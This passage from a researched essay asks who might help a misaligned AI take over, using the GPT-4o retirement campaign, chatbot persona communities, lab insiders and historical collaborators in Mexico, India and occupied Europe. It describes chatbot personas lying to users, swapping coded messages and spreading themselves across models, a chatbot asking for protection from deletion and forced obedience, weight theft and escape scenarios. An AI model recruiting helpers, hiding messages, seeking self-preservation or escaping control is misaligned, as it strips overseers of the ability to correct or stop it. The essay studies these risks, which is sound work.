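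Most of the demands were about OpenAI's conduct. Of the posts in which Wu found a demand, 46% contained a demand that the company explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% contained a demand for access to the model. About 12% concerned rights and welfare, a category that combines users' rights with those of AIs. None of Wu's ten categories covers AI rule. A few such demands might be among the 377 posts marked "other", which make up only 1.4% of the posts with a demand. The percentages are rough because another AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet published checks of how well it classified the demands.

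About 3.5% of the posts with a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which could mean publishing the model's weights so that anyone could run it. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), which called for publication, reported 1,234 signatures on the day after the model's retirement. Publishing the weights would leave an AI's makers unable to switch it off, which is also the aim of the researcher who secretly copies weights to a foreign server. But the petitioners were openly asking the owner for permission.

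Members of the #keep4o campaign mainly posted online, signed petitions and complained. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning street protests at the company's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, but the report doesn't show how many people attended. Neither Wu nor Lai reports anyone trying to steal GPT-4o, although a person planning to do so would be unlikely to announce it publicly.

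There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised any of this. The episode is still relevant to an AI that wants political cover, because thousands of people campaigned, unpaid, against the retirement of an AI, and OpenAI gave way once. The AI companies opposing such an AI would also be unpopular. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the AIMS results, reports that only 23% of American adults trusted them. Companies can also make themselves more unpopular. Wu records that an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o badly aligned and wrote that he hoped it would die soon.

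### Organisations for AI rights

Groups concerned with the rights or welfare of AIs are mostly small, and nobody has published a count of their members. The Sentience Institute does research, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes its studies and journal articles from that year. The United Foundation of AI Rights is an advocacy group that Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded with a chatbot called Maya. In 2025 he told the Guardian that three humans and seven AIs led it. The chatbot's output included requests for protection from deletion and forced obedience.

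Protecting AIs from deletion would leave people in charge of nearly everything else, but protecting them from forced obedience could leave people unable to correct an AI that was doing harm. Concern for AIs leads one commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to oppose research on corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He thinks this research would make AIs more like slaves, and he wants researchers to make AIs friendly instead. He isn't asking to be ruled by a misaligned AI, but if his policy prevailed and the friendliness research failed, people would have no way to stop one.

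### Communities around chatbot personas

Some users have acted on an AI's suggestions in ways that look more like recruitment. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched by hand for people who thought they had "awakened" a conscious personality in a chatbot. She estimates that she looked through hundreds if not thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a surge that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. She gives no firm count, and because she went looking for such accounts, her search can't show what share of users they were.

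Lopez describes a typical course of events in which a user introduces the persona on Reddit, often with a long statement by the persona about its own awareness, and the two then start a project together. Some users spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, while others save "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it on another company's model. Users have also set up forums and websites, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. Some let their personas exchange messages in a code that most people can't read at sight.

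A few of the personas and their users wrote plans for replacing present civilisation. Lopez calls these attempts "very silly", and in one coded exchange that she deciphered, the personas endorsed non-violence. She thinks it more likely that the pattern emerged without a plan, as a parasite can evolve without intending anything, than that the personas were deliberately preparing a takeover.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that users who sincerely believed they had met conscious beings in trouble were offering a misguided kind of humanitarian aid. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explained much of their behaviour, but thought the personas had also inflated their sense of importance. Better information about how chatbots work might persuade an altruist to stop, but someone who enjoys feeling specially chosen has a reason to ignore it.

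These users were not collaborators in any useful sense, since a prompt posted on Reddit gives an AI hardly any power over other people. But they did several jobs, unpaid, that would be useful to an escaped AI, such as moving a persona between companies and finding new users for it. The activity was also fragile. It declined from August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and Lopez found that users most often regained their judgement after the AI told them too blatant a lie.

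### From opinion to covert help

Holding an opinion about AI, arguing for it in public and secretly helping an AI are very different things. The researcher on the hotel balcony expressed an opinion, and the people who signed the GPT-4o petition were advocates. Covert help means breaking rules and hiding it, usually at some personal risk, and neither opinion nor advocacy is a good guide to who would do that.

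People often act differently from what they say. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When he later wrote to these businesses, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who replied was not always the one who had met the couple, but refusing strangers by letter was evidently easier than refusing them in person. Similarly, it is probably easier to say that human extinction would be acceptable than to help cause it.

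There appears to be no publicly reported case of a person secretly helping an AI because they believed that AI should replace humanity. The closest well-known case involved concern for an AI's welfare. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He arranged for a lawyer to speak with it and published one of his own conversations with it. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He argued publicly that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, but he never proposed that it should rule anyone.

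Beliefs about AI can lead people to extreme acts, though the known examples come from opponents of AI. Callers told the police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people (Fortune, 2026). Holly Elmore of Pause AI, a group that rejects breaking the law, said she had earlier expelled him in a dispute over tactics.

Successionists may be committed to their cause even though there are no similar cases among them. Opponents of AI have to stop something powerful companies want to do, whereas a successionist at one of those companies can advance her cause by doing her job well. She would have a reason to act secretly only if the company decided to delete, restrain or retrain an AI that she thought should inherit the future. Few successionists have yet had to choose between their employer and such an AI, so their good behaviour is weak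 evidence about what they would do.

Successionists' access to AI systems matters more than their number. If 2% of American adults were successionists, that would be about five million people, but almost none of them could do more for an AI than argue on its behalf or lend it a little money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leading laboratories employ 10,000 people, 2% of them are successionists, one in ten employees can access the weights of the best models, and one successionist in twenty would secretly help an AI. On average, there would then be one employee who had access and would help. If employees' choices are independent, the chance of at least one such person is about 63%, rising to 95% if 6% of the staff were successionists.

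Ordinary security rules could greatly reduce that danger. If a second employee, chosen at random from those with access, had to approve every copy of the weights, the willing insider would succeed only if that colleague was also willing or failed to check. On the same assumptions, one colleague in a thousand would be willing. The insider could look for an ally beforehand, but she would risk being reported, just as an AI would if it tried to recruit people.

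The approval rule would not restrain the people who make the rules. A chief executive with successionist beliefs could give an AI more authority or cut the budget for safety research and call it a business decision, without smuggling anything out of the company. According to the interview that Qureshi summarises, so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may weigh heavily in decisions affecting everyone. Those beliefs are also the hardest to survey, because respondents to an anonymous questionnaire would be easy to identify among only a dozen people.

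## What do the Spanish conquests and colonial rule show about local allies?

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to help a misaligned AI conquer other people, but many have faced a similar choice with foreign conquerors. The best-known case is Mexico. Nearly all the soldiers who took the Aztec capital with Hernán Cortés came from other parts of Mexico and had their own reasons for fighting, though in the popular version he overthrew the empire in two years with about 500 Spaniards.

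### The alliance against Tenochtitlan

The capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Its rulers collected tribute from hundreds of smaller states and mostly let them govern themselves. Cortés defied the Spanish governor of Cuba and landed in 1519 with his 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Totonacs, a coastal people who resented the tribute, were the first to join him.

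Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a confederation of perhaps 300,000 people in the middle of Aztec territory. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that Tlaxcala had kept the empire out for decades. But when the Spaniards arrived, Tlaxcala attacked them. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote that the Tlaxcaltecs took the newcomers for friends of the Aztecs. This was a reasonable guess, because Totonacs who paid tribute to the Aztecs were marching with the Spaniards.

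After several battles in September 1519, the Tlaxcaltec leaders made peace with the Spaniards and then allied with them. They had just seen how well the Spaniards fought, and the Aztecs had long cut off Tlaxcala's supplies of salt and cotton. Xicotencatl the Elder, one of the rulers, favoured the alliance, but his son, who had commanded the army, distrusted the Spaniards.

Several thousand Tlaxcaltecs went with Cortés to Tenochtitlan, where he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. The city rose against the Spaniards in the summer of 1520 and drove them out with heavy losses. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could easily have destroyed them. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, and the younger Xicotencatl wanted to accept, but Tlaxcala's other leaders refused. According to later Tlaxcaltec accounts, they had first made Cortés promise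 them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring territory, though historians doubt that he agreed to all of it.

Other states made different choices, and some changed sides. Texcoco, one of the empire's three leading cities, split when one royal brother fought for Cortés and another for Tenochtitlan. Tlacopan, the third, stayed loyal to the Aztecs. Several lakeside towns joined the Spaniards once the siege was going badly for the capital. The Purépecha kingdom to the west, an old enemy of the Aztecs, refused to help them and stayed out of the war. Neutrality did not protect the kingdom. It submitted to Spain soon afterwards, and in 1530 a Spanish official had its last ruler killed.

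In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies for the final assault in May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Historians use a similar figure for the Spaniards. The other figures are much less certain, since nobody counted the native armies and the chroniclers had reasons to exaggerate. Carballo writes only of "tens of thousands" of Tlaxcaltec warriors. But even with 50,000 allies, a low estimate, the Spaniards would have been about 2% of the army, and with 200,000 they would have been about 0.5%.

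Besides fighting, the allies fed and guided the Spanish army and sheltered it after its defeat. Thousands of Tlaxcaltec porters carried thirteen ships over the mountains in pieces so the Spaniards could control the lake. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a coastal town had given to Cortés, interpreted for him. Some Mexicans still use a form of her name as an insult for people who prefer foreign things to their own, though she arguably owed no loyalty to the people who had enslaved her.

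The two armies at Tenochtitlan may therefore have been about the same size. Spanish steel, horses and cannon mattered a great deal, but 1,000 Spaniards did not defeat 300,000 opponents on their own. This leaves unexplained how the Spanish, the smallest group in the winning alliance, ended up ruling all the others.

### What Tlaxcala kept and lost

The Tlaxcaltecs did better out of the conquest than most. Carballo reports that they argued successfully for semi-autonomous status as a recognised "Indian Republic", which lasted for the rest of the sixteenth century. Their own nobles continued to govern them, and the king granted Tlaxcala the title of city in 1535. They also avoided the system in which the Crown assigned whole towns to individual Spaniards, who could demand goods and labour from the residents. Tlaxcala survives as Mexico's smallest state.

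But the Tlaxcalans lost the independence they had defended against the Aztecs. They owed the Crown maize every year despite the promises they remembered, and they gave up their gods for Christianity. They also fought in Spain's later wars, from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The younger Xicotencatl left the army shortly before the siege, and Cortés had him hanged. Epidemics killed most of Tlaxcala's people over the following century, as they did across central Mexico.

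Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties with them. This is truer of some allies than of Tlaxcala. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala joined the Spaniards against their rivals, the K'iche', in 1524. Within months the Spanish commander demanded so much gold that the Kaqchikel rebelled, and the fighting lasted for years.

Tlaxcala had access to the Spanish Crown, a power above the conquerors, which the Kaqchikel lacked at the crucial moment. The Crown did not want Cortés and his friends to become independent lords, so it had reason to listen when their allies complained. In the mid-1500s, Tlaxcala's council commissioned a huge painted cloth showing its part in the conquest and sent one copy to the king. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of mixed Spanish and Tlaxcaltec descent, took another illustrated history to Spain.

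These documents may also be biased, because allies of a successful conqueror have reason to remember their choice as early and willing. Carballo explains that the Tlaxcaltecs were negotiating for privileges, so they presented themselves as having always been loyal to Spain. In Muñoz Camargo's history, the people of Tlaxcala welcome Cortés with turkeys, but the Huamantla Map, which the neighbouring Otomi people painted on bark paper later in the century, shows mounted Spaniards beheading people.

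Carballo thinks the two sides misunderstood each other from the beginning. In central Mexico, a victorious state took tribute from its neighbours but didn't try to control their politics, religion or economy. The Tlaxcaltecs would have expected much the same from Spain. They probably thought they were helping replace one tribute-collector with another that would owe them a favour.

### From Mexico to AI takeover

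Kokotajlo thinks these events make AI takeover more plausible. He argues that an AI could take over without godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. He discusses Cortés and two other conquerors of the same period.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. The new emperor, Atahualpa, let him approach because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. Pizarro captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and raised a huge rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco.

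Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, usually about a thousand men at a time, and tried to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 but failed to take Aden in 1513, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he completed this plan by 1513. He was still remarkably successful for a commander from such a small country.

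Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with cunning and somewhat better technology can sometimes conquer large regions quickly, even when it knows little about the place and its members are fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him, and the conquerors of Peru fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo argues that an AI might also need only a moderate advantage in persuasion, planning and military software. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

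Kokotajlo also suggests that the conquerors' cunning came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, while the rulers they met had no experience of such people. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. But this comparison leaves out that Cortés could claim to speak for a great king overseas and that more Spaniards kept arriving by ship. The 500 warriors would have had no reinforcements, and their neighbours would have known where they came from.

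Kokotajlo answers the objection that he picked unusual successes by arguing that conquerors from one small corner of Europe won three such victories within a few decades, with few failures. But some Spanish campaigns did fail or only partly succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto's expedition wandered through the same region for years without conquering anything. In Yucatán, the Spaniards made unreliable alliances with Maya noble families and never controlled the whole peninsula.

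The failures suggest that Spanish cunning worked best against an empire. The Aztec and Inca states had an emperor to capture, a tribute system to take over and many subjects who hated the government. Florida had none of these on the same scale. If this is right, an AI would find it easier to take over a world that had already put most of its power in a few hands.

Some local rulers also tried to exploit the conquerors' quarrels with one another. While Cortés was holding him hostage, Moctezuma sent gifts to Cortés's rival Narváez. Manco Inca sheltered Spaniards who had fought on the losing side of Peru's civil war, and they murdered him.

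### Disease or diplomacy?

Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. Matthew Barnett thought disease was the main cause of the American conquests. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, which reached Mexico in 1520 with Narváez's expedition and killed Moctezuma's successor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started the civil war. On this view, the conquests are very weak evidence of what a clever newcomer could do to a healthy society.

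Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also argued that if the Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards 10,000 to one, an epidemic that killed 90% of them would still leave 1,000 Aztecs for every Spaniard. Barnett objected that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because too few people are left to give orders or bring in the harvest. Kokotajlo at first said his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests.

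In Mexico, disease cannot explain why Cortés found his most important allies, because Tlaxcala made its alliance in September 1519, months before anyone there had smallpox. Disease may help explain why he ended up ruling them. Smallpox killed native people on both sides but very few Spaniards. It also killed several allied rulers, and their towns accepted successors whom Cortés had approved. An outsider who can't catch the disease becomes the natural person to settle disputes over succession.

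The historian Matthew Restall makes a different objection in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). One of the myths is that a handful of Spaniards toppled the empire through better weapons and courage. Carballo calls this a blatant falsehood because it leaves out the native guides, interpreters and soldiers. Restall describes looking for local allies as standard Spanish procedure. When Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards inside would probably have died without their Andean allies. The number of these allies grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles joined the Spanish side.

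Restall's objection changes the lesson of the conquests without refuting Kokotajlo, who himself says they succeeded largely through diplomacy. Native powers were already fighting wars when the Spaniards arrived, and they used the Spaniards to help win those wars. Where people have no such wars, a moderately cunning newcomer will find it much harder to gain allies.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

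Conquest took a few years, but colonial rule lasted for generations with very few Europeans on the spot. In a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the historian Ronald Robinson argued that this was possible because local people did most of the governing, policing and tax collecting. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues summarise his view that local collaboration helped to create, preserve and finally dissolve empires. *Informal Empire* adds that the theory also covered places that Europeans dominated without formally governing.

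In Robinson's account, a collaborator has to keep two bargains at once, one with the colonial power and one with his own people. For example, a headman might collect taxes for a colonial governor and keep a tenth. The governor needs him only while the villagers obey him, and they obey him only while he protects them from the governor's worst demands. If the governor doubles the tax, the headman must either refuse and lose his job or collect it and lose the villagers' obedience. When enough headmen fail, the governor has to find other local partners, rule more directly at greater expense, or leave.

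In Egypt, a standard example, rulers borrowed heavily from European banks in the 1860s and 1870s and squeezed their subjects to pay the interest. They lost control of the country in an army revolt, and Britain invaded in 1882. Bührer and colleagues describe a slower breakdown in other colonies, where governments replaced chiefs with salaried officials in the late nineteenth century and so lost touch with the people they ruled. They count this among the main causes of the end of European empire.

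They also think Robinson drew too simple a line between colonisers and colonised, and paid too much attention to elites, when clerks, soldiers and interpreters also made bargains. Cooperation was tied to force, because colonial governments usually turned to violence when it failed. Documents that record consent are poor evidence of it, since European officials wanted such documents and often used threats to get them.

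Bührer and colleagues mostly prefer the word "cooperation", but they keep "collaboration" for people who voluntarily served an empire knowing that it would destroy their society's way of governing itself. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had long served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He described how British corruption was draining Bengal's wealth, and he did not expect the British ever to understand the country. The historian Christopher Bayly called men like him "uneasy collaborators". Khan comes closer than the Tlaxcaltecs to someone who knowingly sides with a misaligned AI, because he understood fairly well what he was helping.

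### The Bengal Army in 1857

British India shows how much an empire could depend on such bargains and what happened when a large one failed. Until 1858 the East India Company, a trading business with its own armies, ruled about two-thirds of the subcontinent. Most of its soldiers were Indian infantrymen, known as sepoys. Herring explains that they cost far less than Europeans, were easy to recruit and fell ill less often. They were also effective. At Buxar in 1764, according to the National Army Museum, about 7,000 Company troops defeated an army of nearly 40,000.

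By 1857 the Bengal Army, the largest of the Company's three, had 135,000 Indian soldiers and 24,000 Europeans, according to the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* Estimates of the number of European soldiers in all of India range from 35,000 to 43,000. The sepoys had complaints about pay, promotion and pensions, and many feared that the British meant to convert them to Christianity. Then a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. In May, soldiers at Meerut mutinied and marched to Delhi, and the revolt spread across much of northern India.

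David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that the sepoys' grievances as employees mattered more than religion. His rough count of the Bengal native infantry, leaving out men who were on leave and later returned, comes to about 66,000:

| What happened to them in 1857–58 | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutinied | 36,750 | 55% |
| British disarmed them | 21,645 | 33% |
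| British disbanded them | 2,192 | 3% |
| Stayed loyal | 5,748 | 9% |

The 9% understates loyalty, because the British disarmed many regiments on suspicion alone. The 55% probably overstates enthusiasm for the revolt. The Indian officer Sitaram Pandy wrote that some men did not want to rebel but feared that the British would punish their whole regiment anyway. Among Indian officers, 16% stayed loyal, compared with 9% of other ranks, and David thinks this was because the officers were older and closer to a pension. People who expect a future payment have a reason to keep a bargain, if they trust the payer.

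The rebels tried to offer better terms. The old Mughal emperor's government in Delhi promised infantrymen 10 rupees a month, when the Company paid seven. But the Delhi government had no reliable revenue, and in early September 1857 its soldiers got one rupee each. David quotes a spy's report that wounded rebels said the British would have treated them better.

Britain kept India after much of the Bengal Army rebelled in 1857 partly because other Indians helped it. The East India Company's other two armies, in Madras and Bombay, stayed mostly loyal, and Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas fought for the British. The Company had conquered the Sikh kingdom only eight years earlier, with an army that included Bengal sepoys. The National Army Museum says the Sikhs sided with Britain partly because they feared a return to Mughal rule, and notes that they had little in common with the high-caste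 Hindus of the Bengal Army. Few people on either side thought of themselves primarily as Indians.

By 1859 there were 98,000 European troops in India. A royal commission under Jonathan Peel recommended keeping about 80,000 and limiting the number of Indian soldiers for each of them. If we apply its limits to the whole force, the change looks like this:

| | European | Indian | Indians per European |
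|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1857 | 24,000 | 135,000 | 5.6 |
| Bengal, proposed 1859 | 50,000 | up to 100,000 | 2 |
| Madras and Bombay, proposed 1859 | 30,000 | up to 90,000 | 3 |

The commission also wanted Europeans to control nearly all the artillery, and Indian regiments to mix different castes and peoples. According to *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia entry, the sole aim of official policy in these years was to make the army reliable. By the early 1880s there were roughly 70,000 British soldiers in India and 125,000 Indian ones. So although the British could make it harder for Indian soldiers to rebel together, they still depended on a mostly Indian army, even after a revolt in which they nearly lost the country.

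This dependence lasted until the end of British rule. More than two million Indians served in the Second World War, but in 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British officials could no longer be sure that Indian troops would put down a national uprising. Britain left the following year. Robinson's theory explains this well, though Britain was also bankrupt and its government wanted to leave.

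### Where an AI would differ

The conquerors needed their allies long after the conquest, which gave those allies some bargaining power. Spain was still using Tlaxcaltec soldiers and settlers on its frontiers late in the sixteenth century, and Britain relied on sepoys for almost two hundred years, because European soldiers were expensive, caught tropical diseases and took months to arrive. But an AI might stop needing human labour within a few years of learning to build good robots. The Peel Commission discussed how to mix castes in a regiment because Britain needed Indian soldiers, and it would have had little reason to do so if it could have ordered 135,000 obedient machines instead.

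An AI that controlled everything would also have nobody above it for its allies to appeal to. Tlaxcala's petitions to the king had some success because he and the conquerors wanted different things. Allies of an AI would have to rely on its willingness to keep its promises.

The Spaniards and their allies were all human, so they could eat the same food, fall in love and have children together. Xicotencatl the Elder gave a daughter to one of Cortés's captains, and millions of Mexicans today descend from both sides. Conquest was terrible for the conquered, but the conquerors needed a country where humans could live, and an AI might not.

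The allies could not foresee how strong the conquerors would become. In 1519 the Tlaxcaltecs saw a few hundred tired men, and they could not have known how many more would come or what smallpox would do. Fifty years later, perhaps 60,000 Spaniards lived in Mexico, so their number had doubled every seven years or so. An escaped AI that doubled its copies every month would grow by the same factor in seven months, and its first helpers would have even less time to notice that they had misjudged it.

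On the other hand, people today know more than the Tlaxcaltecs did. They can read the history of Mexico and many published arguments about what an AI might do. The Inca court seems to have known nothing of what had happened to Moctezuma when it let Pizarro come so close. But people who know of a danger may still make a bargain. Khan understood the British well and worked for them anyway, because the government his family had served was collapsing and he needed a place in the next one.

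The Tlaxcaltecs are poor examples of people who betray their own side, because the Aztecs were never on their side. They had no word that grouped them with the Aztecs against Spain. "Indian" was a European label, and calling the Tlaxcaltecs traitors only began to make sense when a Mexican nation arose three centuries later. Similarly, the Sikhs who fought for the British in 1857 were not deserting an India they believed in.

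Most people already see themselves as part of humanity and would see an AI's attack on humanity as an attack on themselves, which ought to make open collaboration rarer than it was in Mexico. But a government that hates its neighbour may not see siding with an AI as a choice between humans and machines, just as the Tlaxcaltecs did not see siding with the Spanish as a choice between Mexico and Spain.

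Mexico and India are therefore better evidence about alliances between rivals than about people who help an invader against a community they consider their own. The countries Germany occupied in the Second World War are closer to the second case, because their citizens had a strong sense of nationality and some still helped the occupier.

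## What does Nazi-occupied Europe show about who collaborates?

Between April and June 1940, Germany conquered Norway, the Netherlands and France, and some citizens of each country soon began working for the Germans. Historians call them collaborators but disagree about how much help a person had to give to count as one. A Norwegian who volunteered for the SS clearly qualifies. A Dutch registrar who continued to maintain the population records, which the Germans used to find Jews, is harder to classify because he was doing the same job as before the war.

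### How many people collaborated?

At the end of the war, French military intelligence held a 2,106-page list of suspected collaborators. Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020), in *Heroes and Villains*, transcribed it and found 95,314 names, about 0.24% of a population of 40 million. The largest groups were 17,968 members of the Rassemblement National Populaire, a fascist party, and 15,404 members of the Milice, a French militia that hunted Jews and resisters.

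The list is far from complete. It names 9,403 members of another fascist party, the Parti Populaire Français (PPF), but French historians quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Heroes and villains* (2024) say the party had 40,000 to 50,000. Historians estimate that all the French collaborationist movements together had around 200,000 members.

Norway and the Netherlands each had one main Nazi party. Vidkun Quisling led Nasjonal Samling in Norway, and Anton Mussert led the National Socialist Movement, or NSB, in the Netherlands. The usual figures are roughly these:

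| | Population | Last pre-war national vote | Peak wartime membership | Members per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Nasjonal Samling | 3 million | 1.8% (1936) | 43,000 | 14 |
| Netherlands, NSB | 9 million | 4.2% (1937) | 100,000 | 11 |
| France, all such groups | 40 million | not comparable | 200,000 (whole war) | 5 |

Quisling's party won only about 27,000 votes in 1936, but it had more members than that under the occupation. Some of the newcomers believed in the party, and others joined because it now handed out jobs.

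Most of the help that Germany received came from people outside the fascist parties. Werner Best, a senior official in the German administration in Paris, calculated in 1941 that there was one German official for every 15,000 people in occupied France, every 5,500 in the Netherlands and every 3,700 in Norway. In *Vichy France and the Jews*, the historians Michael Marrus and Robert Paxton put the German police in occupied France in 1942 at about 3,000 men, compared with about 100,000 French police. That July, French police, few of whom belonged to a fascist party, arrested about 13,000 Jews in Paris in two days, and the Germans deported nearly all of those arrested to Auschwitz.

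Active resisters were also a small minority. Paxton estimated from post-war records that they made up about 2% of French adults. Most people neither actively resisted nor collaborated. According to Cagé and colleagues, censors, who read about 300,000 letters a week, estimated that 20% to 30% of the public still supported the government's collaboration after the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942. That is dozens of times the share who joined collaborationist groups, though some letter-writers probably wrote what they thought a censor wanted to read.

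### Reasons of state

In a 1968 essay, *Collaborationism in France during World War II*, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann drew the distinction most historians still use, between collaboration for reasons of state and collaborationism. In the first, a government cooperates with the occupier to protect what it considers the national interest, either grudgingly or because it sees a chance to gain something. Collaborationists cooperate because they sympathize with the occupier's cause, and those in France wanted their country to become more like Nazi Germany.

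The French government at Vichy first collaborated for reasons of state. The armistice left two-fifths of the country unoccupied, and in July 1940 parliament voted 569 to 80 to give full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, the 84-year-old hero of the First World War battle of Verdun. According to a review in Law & Liberty of Robert Gildea's history of the Resistance, to the extent that the French agreed on anything, it was that Pétain was right to stop fighting. He and his ministers expected Germany to win. They wanted a good place for France in a German Europe and a chance to replace the republic with a more authoritarian regime.

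Vichy sometimes acted against Germany to protect its own sovereignty. Its counter-intelligence service arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and executed several dozen, according to a review of Simon Kitson's book in Reviews in History. But protecting sovereignty could also lead Vichy to help the Germans. In July 1942 the head of the French police, René Bousquet, agreed that his men would arrest foreign Jews, and he sought German recognition of his force's independence in return. The French police then made arrests that the Germans didn't have the men to make themselves.

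In the Netherlands the queen and her ministers fled to London, but the civil servants stayed. The chapter *Initial choices and conditions* recounts that the government had prepared guidelines in 1937–38, which told officials to remain at their posts as long as their work did the population more good than it did the enemy. This was a poor guide for officials who faced one request at a time, because at each step they could tell themselves that a replacement would be worse. In October 1940 the Germans asked Dutch civil servants to declare whether they had Jewish ancestry, and almost all of them signed. Jewish officials were then dismissed, Jews were registered, and eventually more than 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews were deported.

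Norway's king and government also escaped, and its Supreme Court resigned in December 1940. The Germans governed through their own commissioner and relied more on Quisling's party, which was much less useful to them than a working civil service. In 1942 Quisling ordered the country's teachers into a Nazi-run union, and between 8,000 and 10,000 refused in writing. His police arrested about 1,000 and sent roughly half to forced labour in the Arctic, but he still had to abandon the plan.

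An AI that won over a government would gain the work of officials who disliked it, as Germany did in France. The Dutch case also suggests that an official with a sincere rule about when to resign may never decide that the time has come.

### Profit, status, coercion and belief

Hoffmann's distinction describes policies better than people. All four motives that might lead people to side with an AI appear in the records of the occupation, usually mixed together.

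The clearest case of collaboration for profit is the Henneicke Column, a group of about fifty Dutchmen. In 1943 the Germans paid them a modest bounty of 7.50 guilders for each Jew they found in hiding. The journalist Ad van Liempt, who reconstructed their accounts from the archives, found that they handed over more than 8,000 people.

Quisling wanted status. He had been minister of defence in the early 1930s, but voters had rejected his party twice. On the evening of the German invasion of Norway, he went on the radio and declared himself prime minister. Hitler dropped him within a week. The Germans later gave him the title of minister-president, but their commissioner kept the real power. Ambition helps explain why Quisling acted when he did, but he was also a convinced fascist.

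Mathilde Carré collaborated under threat. She helped run Interallié, an Allied spy network in France, until the Germans arrested her in November 1941. Faced with a probable death sentence, she gave up her colleagues almost at once and then worked for German intelligence. She knew what she was doing but was hardly free, like the engineer whose daughter an AI has photographed as a threat.

The writer Robert Brasillach acted from belief. He edited the newspaper *Je suis partout*, where he called for the death of republican politicians and, in September 1942, urged the authorities to deport Jewish children along with their parents. He was already a successful author, and nobody had to threaten him.

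### Pétain and the veterans of Verdun

Respected people can make a course of action acceptable to others. Cagé and colleagues used the Battle of Verdun to try to measure how much Pétain made collaboration acceptable. French regiments recruited from particular areas, and the army rotated them through Verdun in 1916. Pétain commanded there only from 26 February to 1 May, so whether a town's regiment served under him or his successors was close to chance.

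They used the list of 95,314 names to compare the regiments' home municipalities, about 35,000 places. Places whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun had about 7% more listed collaborators per head, give or take roughly four points. Places whose regiments had fought there under other generals showed no clear difference. Cagé and colleagues (2023) report the same 7% in the version published in the *American Economic Review*, and also find that the Pétain municipalities moved to the right politically between the wars.

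French historians criticised both the regimental data and the list of collaborators used in this comparison, in an exchange that Gelman summarises. By 1916 the army had thoroughly mixed men from different areas in its regiments. Of the infantrymen recruited at Châteauroux in the class of 1914 who had died by the end of 1916, only 10% were serving in the town's own regiment. The historians also pointed out that nobody knows exactly who compiled the list or how. It includes only 1,550 economic collaborators, though there must have been very many.

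The economists replied that mixing would make them underestimate the true effect. That is right on average, but Gelman notes that it also weakens the signal relative to the noise, so a positive result is more likely to be an exaggeration. He also worries that the list contains only a small and unrepresentative part of the real total. The list seems to include about a fifth of the PPF's members. If it captured 20% of collaborators in one group of towns and 21.4% in the other, the second group would appear to have 7% more collaborators even if people in both groups behaved the same way.

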